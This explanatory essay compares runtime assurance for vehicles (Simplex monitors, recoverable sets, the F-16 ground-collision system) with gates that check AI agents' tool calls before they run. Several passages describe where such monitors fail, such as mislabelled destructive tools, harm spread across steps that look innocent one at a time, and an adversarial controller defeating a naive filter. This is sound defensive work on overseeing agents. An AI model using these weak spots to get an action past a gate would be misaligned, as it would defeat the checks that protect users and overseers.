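# Recovery Margins in Vehicles and Pre-Execution Checks on Irreversible AI Actions

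## What does it mean to check an AI system before or during its actions?

Runtime assurance is an engineering method for keeping a system safe while it runs. A monitor watches a controller that nobody has fully verified and overrides it when necessary. Engineers developed the method for aircraft, cars, robots and spacecraft. Developers of AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task by choosing actions and having software carry them out, now face a similar problem. Agents sometimes make mistakes when they send email, change database records or run code, so developers have begun to check an agent's requested actions before they run. How much developers can borrow from the methods used in vehicles depends largely on how long a mistake stays correctable.

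A driver looking at a phone is heading towards a wall at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour). If full braking slows the car by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 25 metres to stop. At 60 metres from the wall, an automatic brake can wait another 1.75 seconds and still prevent the crash, though a careful engineer would set it to act earlier in case the road is wet or the sensor is slow. The American road-safety institute IIHS reports in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that 20 manufacturers have met a voluntary commitment to fit these brakes to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States.

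Suppose a shop asks an agent to email its 4,000 customers about a sale, and the agent writes the wrong price into the message. Until the software hands the message to a mail server, someone can stop it by deleting the request. Under IETF's *RFC 5321* (2008), the internet's mail-transfer standard, a receiving server that answers "250 OK" accepts responsibility for delivering or relaying the message and must not lose it for frivolous reasons. The protocol has no command for taking a message back. If the software sends the messages one by one, a person who notices the error after the tenth can still stop the rest, but not if a single request covers the whole list.

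### The monitor and the backup

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement in vehicles. A primary controller, which may be a human pilot, a planning program or a neural network, proposes commands aimed at performance. A monitor watches the vehicle's state and each proposed command. If a command would endanger the vehicle, a simpler, trusted backup controller replaces or adjusts it. Otherwise the command passes unaltered.

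In May 2016, a system of this kind saved a student pilot over Arizona. The student lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The student could not respond to the cockpit warnings or the instructor's radio calls. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which serves as a backup to the pilot, then rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

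A monitor that waits for a safety rule to be broken acts too late to prevent the breach. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has hit nothing yet, so it is still in the allowed set, which contains all states in which the system is currently breaking no safety rule. But no brake can stop it in time, so it has left the recoverable set, the allowed states from which the backup can keep the system within the rules from now on. The recovery margin is the shortest time, or number of actions, in which the primary controller could take the system out of the recoverable set. For the car at 60 metres, the margin is a little under 1.75 seconds because the driver might accelerate.

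Engineers like the arrangement because it leaves them much less to prove. Commercial aviation requires evidence of safety against any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours, and engineers often cannot provide it for a neural network. The monitor and the backup are easier to verify because they do not have to perform the task well. The proof about them also holds whatever the primary controller does, so engineers can update that controller without a new proof. The Robotarium, a laboratory that lets outsiders run their own code on its small robots over the internet, relies on this. Checking every submission in advance would take its operators far too long, so they treat each one as a black box and filter its commands to prevent collisions.

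The proof applies to a mathematical model of the vehicle, so it no longer holds if the real vehicle differs too much from the model. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller would do the job, because a monitor adds parts that can fail or be attacked. They also don't regard it as a substitute for having some confidence in the primary controller.

### The path of a tool call

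With agents, the AI model is the primary controller. The term "agent" has no agreed definition, as the AI developer Anthropic acknowledges in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic's working definition is an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code, calling outside services or messaging other agents. A tool call is one action that the agent requests.

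The developer gives the model a description of each tool and its inputs, and the model responds with a structured request, written as text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists the parts of the request as an identifier, the name of the tool and an input object. For the shop, the request might contain the name of a mail-sending tool and the recipients, subject and wording of the email. A developer can place checks even earlier, by training the model to refuse certain tasks or by screening the user's instruction before the model sees it. These early checks have little information about the action, because no recipient or wording exists yet.

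Next, the software around the model parses the request, runs the matching function and feeds the result back to the model, which may then request something else. Between the parsing and the running there is a natural stopping point, and this is where a gate stands. A gate is a check between an agent's request and its execution that allows, blocks or escalates the request, usually to a person. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, lists products that already give developers a hook at this point, among them the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code. The software waits for the gate's decision before it runs the tool. (Uchibeke's company develops such gates, and its reference version could not yet escalate, only allow or deny.)

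Anthropic runs web searches and some code on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished before the customer's software receives any record of it. A check in the customer's software comes too late for these operations, so it has to happen on Anthropic's side.

To send anything, the software also needs credentials, which prove to the mail service that it may act for the shop. Credentials can also limit what the software does. Google assigns permissions called scopes to applications that use Gmail, and advises developers to choose the narrowest scope that meets their needs. An agent that only has permission to see and edit labels cannot send email, even if it badly misunderstands its task. But an agent with permission to send email can still send one with the wrong price.

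The mail servers come last and can also check the mailing. Under the IETF standard, a server may refuse mail for any operational or technical reason that makes sense to its operator. A server might stop the shop's mailing if it exceeds a limit on recipients, but probably wouldn't stop it because of a wrong price.

### What a gate looks at

A pre-execution check can be simple. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes gates for an agent that handles airline bookings in a simulated test. Before the agent makes a call that would change a record, a gate reads the database and applies a written rule. It might check whether the reservation is eligible for cancellation, whether the change would alter the number of passengers, or whether the agent has read the record it is about to overwrite. The gate then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. It doesn't use another AI model, and it reads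 only data that the agent could have read itself.

Other gates rely on a person. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes one for developers. When the model calls a tool that needs approval, the software records an interruption and saves the state of the run instead of running the tool. It resumes from that state once somebody has approved or rejected the call, which may be much later.

The position of a check can affect how well it works. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) reports an experiment with the rule that an agent must not change a record before a verification step has succeeded. One version enforced the rule by tracking which phase of the task the agent appeared to be in and restricting its actions to match. Its rate of unauthorized changes was 4.4%, against 4.3% for an agent with no enforcement. A second version attached the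 rule directly to the tool calls, and none of its 467 changes came before verification. It completed 49% of its tasks, about as many as the unrestricted agent, while the phase-based version completed 20%. The result is narrow because the experiment used one model and a rule that software can check with certainty. Still, it agrees with OpenAI's advice to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect, since a check on the user's instruction runs only for the first agent in a chain and a later agent may take the action.

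A gate also needs a way to identify which calls need checking. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's supplier label it as read-only or destructive, and an application can use these labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. A tool without labels counts as potentially destructive. But the labels are only hints, and a dishonest supplier can label a tool as read-only when it deletes files.

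### Commit, and what remains possible after it

An effect commits when it becomes durable or visible to others, so that the system cannot simply discard it. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) say that a change to a local file commits when the software moves it from a working copy into the real workspace, and a message commits when the software sends it to a person or an outside service. By this definition, the shop's email commits slightly before the "250 OK", but the difference is too short to be useful.

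Staging means preparing an effect and holding it back until a check has cleared it. Chen and colleagues' system, Cordon, keeps file changes in a shadow copy and outgoing messages in an outbox while the agent works. They delay these effects because steps that look harmless individually can cause harm together. For example, an agent investigating an outage might read logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarize them and post the summary to colleagues. A gate that checks only the last call may not detect a problem.

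After commit, the shop can still use compensation, a later action that offsets an earlier one without erasing the fact that it happened, such as sending a correction or honouring the wrong price. An action is irreversible if no later action can undo its committed effect, even if compensation softens it. Whether an action is irreversible depends on what the system controls. *Parallax* (2026) proposes that an agent's software take a snapshot before every file deletion or database write, so that nothing inside the system's own domain is irreversible. It makes exceptions for sent emails, published messages and calls to other companies' services, and requires human approval for irreversible actions of that kind.

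Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls on its public interface were irreversible, such as emailing a customer, and that 73% of calls had a human in the loop in some way. An AI model classified each call on its own, without seeing what the customer's systems did next. Nearly half of the calls came from software work, whose many repeated file edits probably lower the irreversible share. The share would be much higher for an agent that only writes to customers.

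### Before, during and afterwards

People can check an agent's action before it executes, watch the agent while it works, or review the record afterwards. Review reveals patterns across many completed runs and can lead to compensation or a better rule for checks before execution, but it can't stop actions that have already happened. Chen and colleagues point out that a late check has more of the agent's actual behaviour to inspect but may no longer be able to prevent the effect.

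As people gain experience with agents, they tend to shift from approving actions beforehand to monitoring them as they happen. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Over a similar span of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, and argues that oversight doesn't require approving every action as long as a person can step in when it matters. That seems right to me for editing code, because edits are usually easy to reverse even if the person steps in too late to prevent them.

 

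A programmer who catches a bad edit a minute late can usually restore the earlier version. That doesn't work for the shop's email, because nobody can intervene after it is sent. OpenAI lets developers save time by running a check in parallel with the agent, but the agent may already have acted by the time the check finishes.

Runtime assurance spans more than one of these moments. Its monitor inspects each command before it reaches the brakes or the control surfaces, as a gate would, and also watches the vehicle as it moves. Unlike the other kinds of check, it usually depends little on any single inspection. If the monitor passes one poor steering command, the car travels perhaps half a metre before the next inspection, and the backup can normally still recover it. An email can't be stopped by a second inspection once it has been sent. Vehicle safety depends on having enough time between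 a bad command and an unrecoverable state to detect the danger, switch to the backup and brake. For agents, the question is what can replace that time when an action takes effect at once.

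## How does a vehicle keep enough room to recover?

A backup can save a vehicle only while a safe maneuver is still physically possible. Engineers therefore try to calculate the last point at which the vehicle can recover, so that the monitor can act before the vehicle reaches it. They describe the vehicle by its state, a list of numbers, such as position and velocity, that is sufficient to predict how the vehicle will move under any given command.

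### Allowed and recoverable states

Hobbs and colleagues write each safety rule as a function φ(x) of the vehicle's state x. The function is zero or more whenever the vehicle obeys the rule. If two aircraft must stay at least 30 metres apart, φ(x) is the distance between them in metres minus 30. The allowed set contains every state in which all of these functions are zero or more.

The recoverable set is a part of the allowed set that the vehicle never leaves once the backup is in control. Control theorists call this property forward invariance. Because the set contains no violations, showing that the vehicle stays inside it rules out future violations without checking every future moment. The set depends on both the vehicle and the backup. For example, a car whose backup can steer around an obstacle may recover from states in which braking alone would fail.

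The standard illustration is the double integrator, a model in which the controller sets the acceleration of an object moving along a line. The object approaches a wall at position 0 from the negative side, so its position x₁ is negative and its distance from the wall is −x₁. Its velocity x₂ is positive when it moves towards the wall, and its acceleration u can be anything from −1 to 1.

At full braking, the object travels x₂²/2 before it stops, so it avoids the wall if x₂²/2 is no more than −x₁. Doubling both sides and rearranging gives the condition for the recoverable set when x₂ is above 0:

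h(x) = −2x₁ − x₂² ≥ 0

If the object is standing still or moving away from the wall, every allowed state is recoverable.

When an object is two units from the wall, the condition holds up to a speed of 2. At a speed of 3, the object breaks no rule there, but it would need 4.5 units to stop, so a collision is inevitable. Full braking would only reduce the speed at impact to about 2.2. Hobbs and colleagues note that heading back towards the recoverable set isn't always the best response at this point, since another manoeuvre might do less damage.

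The formula also shows how quickly a command uses up the reserve. While the object approaches, h changes at a rate of −2x₂(1 + u). Under full braking, u is −1 and h stays constant, so the backup can keep the object inside the set. Coasting reduces h at a rate of 2x₂, and full acceleration reduces it twice as fast. Any command short of full braking therefore uses up the reserve faster at higher speed.

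### The car at 60 metres

The same equations apply to the car in the earlier example, with a braking limit of 8 metres per second squared instead of 1. Its stopping distance is 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres.

In practice, the brakes take effect some time after the danger appears. Suppose checking and switching take 0.3 seconds, during which the driver might accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. The car then covers 6.1 metres during the delay, reaches 20.9 metres per second and needs another 27.3 metres to stop, for a total of 33.4 metres. Most of the increase is the distance covered during the delay, but 2.3 metres comes from the slightly higher speed, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed.

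At 60 metres from the wall, the car has 26.6 metres to spare, or about 1.3 seconds at a steady 20 metres per second. But the recovery margin has to allow for a driver who accelerates from the outset. At 3 metres per second squared, the car would leave the recoverable set after 1.17 seconds. The delay takes up 0.3 seconds of that, which leaves the monitor 0.87 seconds to decide. An engineer who assumed a steady speed would overestimate the time available by about half.

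Even so, a monitor that inspects the car every tenth of a second would get about eight chances to notice the danger.

### Switching to the backup

The best-known design for the switch is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. Its original purpose, according to Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, was to let engineers upgrade control systems safely while they were in operation. The primary controller stays in charge while the vehicle is well inside the recoverable set, and the backup takes over near the edge:

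- if h(x) ≤ ε, apply the backup's command
- otherwise, apply the primary controller's command

Here ε is a small positive number that makes the backup act slightly before the boundary. (Hobbs and colleagues print the inequality the other way round, which would put the primary controller in charge at the edge. Their explanation agrees with the version above.)

Their step-by-step algorithm tests the proposed command as well as the current state. The monitor predicts the state the vehicle would reach after carrying out the command for one step. If that state is recoverable, the vehicle carries out the proposed command; otherwise, it carries out the backup's command.

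Suppose an object starts at rest 1.75 units from the wall, and its primary controller commands full acceleration every tenth of a second. The monitor allows the first 13 commands. The object is then moving at a speed of 1.3 with 0.905 units left, and it needs 0.845 to stop. A fourteenth command would bring it to a speed of 1.4 with 0.77 units left, when it would need 0.98 to stop, so the monitor rejects the command and the object brakes.

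This test requires a way to identify recoverable states. Engineers can compute the set of these states in advance, as with the formula for h, so that the monitor only has to check whether a state belongs to it. But the computation soon becomes intractable as vehicles get more complicated, and methods that remain practical may produce a set much smaller than the true one.

The alternative is to simulate the backup manoeuvre at run time. From the predicted state, the monitor works out where the backup would take the vehicle over the next few seconds. Every point on the way must be allowed. The manoeuvre must also end in a state that engineers already know to be safe indefinitely, because the simulation doesn't show what happens after those few seconds. A car might end up stopped in a safe place. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so it might end up circling clear of obstacles, and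 a spacecraft might end up in a safe orbit.

Simulation works better in changing surroundings because engineers can update the model without recomputing the whole set, but prediction errors tend to grow with the length of the manoeuvre. A simulation that checks separate moments can also miss a violation between them, unless it uses finer steps or an extra buffer.

Near the boundary, control can also switch rapidly back and forth between the primary controller and the backup, which is unpleasant for passengers and may wear out the machinery. Some systems avoid this by leaving the backup in control until the vehicle meets a separate condition for release. Others adjust the command gradually instead of replacing it.

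Hobbs and colleagues describe a gradual method called active set invariance filtering. It picks the command closest to the primary controller's request, subject to a limit on how fast h may fall. A simple version lets h fall at a rate no greater than h. For the double integrator, u can then be at most h/(2x₂) − 1. Two units from the wall, an object moving at a speed of 1 may still accelerate at up to 0.5. At a speed of 1.24 it can no longer accelerate, and at 1.9 it must brake at a rate of at least about 0.9. The intervention is smoother than a sudden switch to full braking, but it starts earlier.

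### A safe plan in reserve

The traditional Simplex architecture needs a backup that engineers have verified in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed this requirement by checking the backup's plans while the system runs. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical machinery.)

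A decision module always stores a complete plan that it has already found safe. For a car, the plan might be to brake to a standstill and stay there. When the primary controller proposes a command, a backup controller builds a new plan that begins with that command, and the module checks the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the vehicle carries out that command and the module stores the rest. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the vehicle carries out the next command from the stored plan.

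Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and its primary controller proposes holding that speed for another tenth of a second. Assume for simplicity that the brakes respond immediately. Continuing for a tenth of a second and then braking takes 27 metres, so the module accepts the plan when the wall is 60 metres away. At 26 metres it would reject the plan, and the car would follow its stored plan to brake at once, which takes 25 metres.

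The system starts with a safe plan and the module replaces it only with another safe plan, which proves that a safe plan is available at every step. This holds however badly either controller behaves, as long as the module never accepts an unsafe plan. A module that rejected every plan would also be safe but useless, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem about when the module does not override the primary controller. The theorem assumes that the primary controller proposes only recoverable commands, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

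Like a gate for an AI agent, the decision module checks an action before execution. It allows the action only if the vehicle will still have a safe way to continue afterwards.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in simulation. In one experiment, 12 robots crossed a circle to reach targets on the opposite side. The module rejected the proposed plan ten times, and every robot reached its target. The smallest distance between any two robots was 1.724 units, and the minimum allowed distance was 1.7.

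In another experiment, groups of simulated F-16s flew towards the centre of a circle. The backup used neural networks designed to prevent collisions between two aircraft, which the researchers had adapted for larger groups. When three aircraft used the networks alone, two came within 175 feet of each other, inside the 500-foot threshold for a near mid-air collision. Under Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, they stayed at least 1,602 feet apart. The architecture also interfered less than the networks did when the networks alone were already safe. Four aircraft stayed at least 5,342 feet apart with the networks alone, but under Black-Box Simplex they took more direct routes and still kept 1,600 feet between them.

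In the hardest case, with 15 aircraft, two collided when the networks acted alone, while Black-Box Simplex kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart. This was only half a foot above the limit, so the result depends on the simulated aircraft following their predicted paths almost exactly. Checking plans quickly enough could also be difficult. The researchers' laptop simulated each aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so checking a 30-second plan for all 15 one after another would take about eight seconds, but the system makes a decision every two seconds. A late check wouldn't endanger the aircraft, because they could follow the stored plan, but it would keep the primary controller from guiding them.

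### How the F-16 system decides when to act

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) also relies on simulation. It predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre, compares it with a digital terrain map plus a safety buffer, and takes control if the path would enter the buffer. On the F-16 it always uses the manoeuvre that saved the student over Arizona, with a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. It releases control once the aircraft is on course to clear the ground.

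The Arizona rescue happened on 5 May 2016, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. As the unconscious student's aircraft fell through 12,500 feet, the instructor radioed an order to recover, then repeated it at 11,000 and 9,000 feet. The system took over at 8,760 feet, according to IBTimes UK's *Unconscious pilot saved seconds from fatal crash by F-16 computer system*.

The aircraft was descending at an average of more than 900 feet per second, so the instructor probably made his three calls within about four seconds. At that rate, it would have covered the last 3,000 feet to the ground in little more than three seconds. *Auto GCAS*, by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, adds that the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled up harder.

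A system that acted much earlier would have left more room for error, but pilots might not have accepted it, because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and an unwanted pull-up can spoil a mission. In 1995, researchers tested how late the system should act by having pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, designers set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the point at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. An activation within that limit doesn't count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

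The same concern shapes the order of the design requirements, which are first to do no harm, then to avoid interfering with the pilot, and then to prevent collisions. The system doesn't activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, or turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn it off. These choices leave some dangerous situations uncovered, but they give pilots less reason to switch the system off and lose its protection entirely.

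The system had saved four pilots by the summer of 2016. By December 2026, it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, as reported in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Israel is about to install the system on its F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to two more types of aircraft.

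The latest count comes from the manufacturer and doesn't include unnecessary activations or crashes that the system failed to prevent. It is still good evidence that a late automatic recovery works in real aircraft. The system is designed to record data about every activation, so investigators don't have to rely only on a pilot's memory.

### What the guarantee assumes

A wet road can make the real vehicle depart from the model behind the proof. If it halves the car's braking to 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 60.7 metres to stop, including the 0.3-second delay. At 60 metres, the car can no longer stop in time, but a monitor that assumes a dry road would calculate that it still has 1.3 seconds to spare.

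Engineers can build such uncertainty into the model. A robust guarantee requires the recovery to succeed for every disturbance within stated bounds, such as any level of grip between wet and dry. A probabilistic guarantee requires the chance of failure to stay below a chosen limit. In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) consider a probabilistic guarantee suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner, where an occasional failure may be tolerable. They are more wary of using one for self-driving cars, because a rare situation can be disastrous yet barely affect the average.

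Either kind of guarantee holds only under the conditions its designers specified. Hsu and colleagues call these conditions the operational design domain, a term from the car industry. They might include the weather, the type of road and the behaviour of other drivers. A guarantee rules out certain failures under these conditions, and it is much more useful when engineers spell them out. Hsu and colleagues therefore reject the common complaint that engineers who seek guarantees are promising absolute safety.

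The monitor also needs accurate information about the vehicle's state. If a sensor places the wall three metres too far away, the car at 20 metres per second loses 0.15 seconds of its margin. Larger errors can make the backup dangerous. With a faulty navigation system, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The F-16 therefore runs separate tests on the system's components, and the automatic recovery doesn't activate if a component it needs has failed.

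Recovery also depends on how often the monitor takes measurements. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used proof-checking software to verify a general version of Simplex for unmanned aircraft systems (UAS). Their proof treats the primary controller as a black box, but it assumes a trusted backup and a monitor that measures often enough to leave the backup time to act. Engineers can use the framework to work out how often that is for a particular aircraft.

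Maderbacher and colleagues criticize many papers on Simplex, including recent ones, for assuming that someone else has already verified the trusted backup and the switching rule. They think this verification is much of the difficulty, because the proof must cover an unlimited future and the available methods don't always reach a conclusion. Black-Box Simplex doesn't require a verified backup, but it still needs an accurate model and a correct decision module. Verifying the backup would be even harder for AI agents built on language models if their recovery behaviour were learned.

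Finally, the vehicle has to start in a recoverable state. Mehmood and colleagues' robots begin at rest, and their aircraft begin with a plan to fly in separate circles forever. On a road, a car can leave a recoverable state even if its controller makes no mistake. If a lorry drops its load 20 metres in front of a car travelling at 20 metres per second, the car can't stop in time. The guarantee covers this only if the designers allowed for it and made the car keep a longer distance from the lorry.

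### When the recoverable set is too small

An engineer could deal with this uncertainty by assuming the worst. A car programmed to always expect a wet road, for example, would brake more than 60 metres from every obstacle, even on dry roads where 33.4 metres would do. The more possibilities the monitor allows for, the smaller the recoverable set becomes and the less the primary controller can do.

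Hsu and colleagues point out that a robot can avoid collisions in a static room by never moving, but then it does no useful work. Some early self-driving prototypes had a milder version of this problem and took the exit ramp after failing to find a safe gap in moderately busy motorway traffic. The ideal filter would use the largest possible recoverable set and override only the commands that would take the vehicle out of it. For complex vehicles, engineers usually have to use a smaller set.

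Maderbacher and colleagues try to enlarge the recoverable set while the system runs. They begin with a region they verified in advance. When the primary controller proposes a command that would take the system outside that region, the software tries to prove that the backup could recover from the new state. If it succeeds, it adds that state, and all the states the backup would pass through, to the recoverable set. If the proof fails, the software can search for a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads back into the known region. It adds the patch to the backup only after verifying it.

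The researchers tested the method on a simulated racing car, using simplified versions of the Formula 1 tracks at Spielberg and Silverstone. The car needed many new proofs on its first lap, but this later settled at around 40 per lap. Computing the initial region took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. After that, checking whether to switch took about 10 milliseconds, and a proof that extended the region took less than a second. A fast car can travel far in that time, so it would need its backup or an already verified plan while it waited.

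Choosing how large an area each proof should cover also involved a trade-off. The software tried to verify a small area around each new state, so that the car wouldn't need another proof for every small change in position. In one test of 15,000 control cycles, which began with no verified region, the smallest areas led to 2,945 successful extensions and 123 interventions by the backup. The largest areas led to 803 extensions and 268 interventions, because it is harder to prove that every state in a larger area is safe.

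Repairing the backup took much longer. Simulating ten laps with repair took 4 hours for Spielberg and 18 hours for Silverstone, so the researchers recommend doing the repair in a simulator before anyone drives the real vehicle. Their model also lets the car change speed instantly, which makes the calculations easier but leaves out braking distance, the factor that limits the car in front of the wall. The experiment is stronger evidence that a recoverable set can adapt to a particular driver than that the method is ready for use in real vehicles.

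Some newer vehicles add another source of uncertainty because they use large general-purpose AI models to interpret sensor data. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose keeping Simplex as the layer that protects such vehicles while they run. They want the perception software to report its uncertainty about an object, or "unknown" when it can't identify it, so that guesses aren't passed to other components as facts. A cautious monitor would then have to plan for a pedestrian at the nearest plausible position, which shrinks the recoverable set again. The proposal is a research agenda, and it is still unclear how much room such a monitor would leave a car in a busy street.

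## What changes when a single action can do lasting harm?

A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers about two metres in a tenth of a second, whatever its controller commands. This is why a monitor can let an untrusted controller drive until the car is fairly close to danger. An AI agent has no such physical limit. If it has permission to send email, it can go from a harmless state to a harmful one in a single step, so a monitor has to check each proposed action before the agent executes it, not just the current state.

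### How far one command can take a vehicle

A vehicle's controller issues commands at short, regular intervals, and the vehicle carries out each one until the next. Engines and brakes have limited force, so engineers can calculate the most the vehicle's state could change in one interval and leave that much margin.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) does this for groups of robots. It estimates how much the most dangerous available command could reduce the safety function h in one step, and switches to the backup whenever h is smaller than that. In effect, this shrinks the recoverable set by the largest possible step. For the object approaching a wall in the previous section, h is twice the distance to the wall minus the square of the speed. At a speed of 1, full acceleration reduces h at a rate of 4, or by 0.4 in a tenth of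 a second. The backup therefore takes over once the object is less than 0.7 units from the wall, although the object needs only 0.5 units to stop.

This estimate is slightly optimistic because the object speeds up during the step. It actually loses 0.42 units, so an object that starts exactly 0.7 units away could end up 0.01 units short of the room it needs. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, account for this error by adding an upper bound on it. Some switching rules still rely on predicting a single control period, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026).

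The monitor also has to allow for the time between its inspections. In *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), the primary controller may continue if every state the robot could reach within two inspection periods, under any commands, is recoverable. The check covers two periods because the monitor won't inspect again for one period, and the backup may need up to another period to act.

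The general condition is short. Let x be the current state and S the recoverable set. Let R(x) be all the states the system could reach from x, under any available commands, before the monitor can notice a problem and bring in the backup. A monitor that looks only at the state can safely leave the primary controller in charge only if

R(x) ⊆ S

which means that every state in R(x) is recoverable.

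The condition holds for the earlier car, 60 metres from a wall, because the car could stop within 33.4 metres even if the driver accelerated throughout the monitor's 0.3-second delay. At the same initial speed, the condition would hold at any distance greater than about 33 metres.

### The same test for an agent

Suppose an agent at a law firm has read a confidential file and can send email. Its state is still recoverable because the file hasn't left the firm. The agent might next summarize the file or save a draft, but it might also send the file to a stranger. R(x) therefore contains a state in which the stranger has the file, and the condition fails because restoring a backup can't undo the disclosure.

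Inspecting more often doesn't help, because even a monitor that checked the state after every action would detect the problem only after the message had been sent. The recovery margin is a single action, which takes almost no time. A monitor that applied the condition strictly would have to take control as soon as the agent had both the file and the mail tool, and could not return control until the agent lost one of them. *POLAR* (2026), which describes a gate for agents that make bookings and payments, adds that later reasoning cannot repair such a mistake once it has reached the outside world.

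A gate avoids this by examining the proposed action together with the state. Let F(x, a) be all the states that could result from taking action a in state x. The gate allows the action only if

F(x, a) ⊆ S

Summarizing the file and emailing a colleague about lunch both pass this test, but sending the file to a stranger fails. If the agent starts in a recoverable state and the gate judges every action correctly, each later state is recoverable too. Simple gates, such as the airline-booking checks in *Reason Less, Verify More*, already work roughly this way.

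Vehicle engineers know this test well. The algorithm from Hobbs and colleagues in the previous section checks the command before the vehicle carries it out. The method from Damare and colleagues switches to the backup if the proposed command could lead to an unsafe state during the next period or an unrecoverable state at the end of it. They prove this keeps the system safe as long as it starts in a recoverable state, and they apply it to a neural network that controls voltage in a small power grid.

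Knowing the command helps only a little with a car, though. If the monitor knows that the driver will hold a steady speed during the 0.3-second delay, it can wait to intervene until the wall is 31 metres away instead of 33.4. With the law firm's agent, knowing the command lets the firm leave the mail tool switched on.

One could also count the pending request as part of the state, which would make the two tests identical. The gate would still have to check the request before it runs.

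A tool call, such as sending an email, can usually wait until the gate allows or blocks it. This gives agents one advantage over cars, which keep moving while their monitors calculate, so a late answer may be useless.

### Predicting what an action will do

F is the difficult part of the gate's test. For a car, F comes from the equations of motion, which engineers can check against a real car on a test track. Nobody has equations for what a customer will do after reading an email. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that filters of this kind require knowledge of how actions affect safety, which the environments of language-model agents don't provide.

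In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) try to build the missing model from an agent's logs. Engineers choose a few yes-or-no facts to represent the whole state, such as whether the agent can write files and whether it is in a protected directory. For each pair of state and action, software counts what happened next in the logs and adds an uncertainty range. If the logs contain too few examples of a pair, the software assumes the worst outcome on a list the engineers wrote. It then calculates an upper bound, valid for any controller, on the chance of irreversible harm within a set number of steps, and forbids individual pairs until the bound is low enough.

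Baheri and Wei tested their filter in a simulated file system with five tools and an option to stop. The agent's job was to write to a production directory after receiving confirmation. It did harm if it gave itself write access there before confirmation and then wrote or deleted something. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a competent agent and contained no harmful sequence. A simpler method treated the logged frequencies as the true probabilities, so it estimated the risk as zero and forbade nothing. An adversarial controller then did harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter stopped that controller by forbidding about four of the 96 state-action pairs. Forbidding every pair with fewer than ten examples in the logs was just as safe, but ruled out 80% of all pairs.

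The researchers then ran seven controllers behind the filter, six of them based on small language models, for 150 episodes each. None did any harm, whereas without the filter the worst did harm in 84.7% of its episodes. The filter didn't need adjusting for each model, because it doesn't depend on how the controller chooses its actions.

The guarantee depends heavily on the chosen facts. When the researchers removed the fact about confirmation, a statistical test detected missing information in four of the seven cases it could examine. But passing the test doesn't prove that the list of facts is complete, and the guarantee fails if the engineers overlook a possible outcome.

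These results suggest that Bensalem and colleagues are too pessimistic about closed systems with a few tools. Some fields also already have good models. *SiLR* (2026) describes a gate for power-grid operations that tries each proposed action in a simulator first. Their pessimism is more convincing for email, where the consequences depend on what strangers do with a message.

### Other differences from vehicles

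Distance changes gradually, so a small error in measuring it usually causes a small error in the margin. But the harm from a message depends on its meaning, and one wrong letter in an address can send a confidential file to a stranger. A gate also can't tell from the message alone whether the user wanted to send it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends checking whether the user intended the action and whether sensitive details in the call came from trusted sources. Bensalem and colleagues separate questions of intent from questions about movement because the information needed to answer them becomes available at different stages. A robot's plan can violate a patient's privacy even if the robot never bumps into anything.

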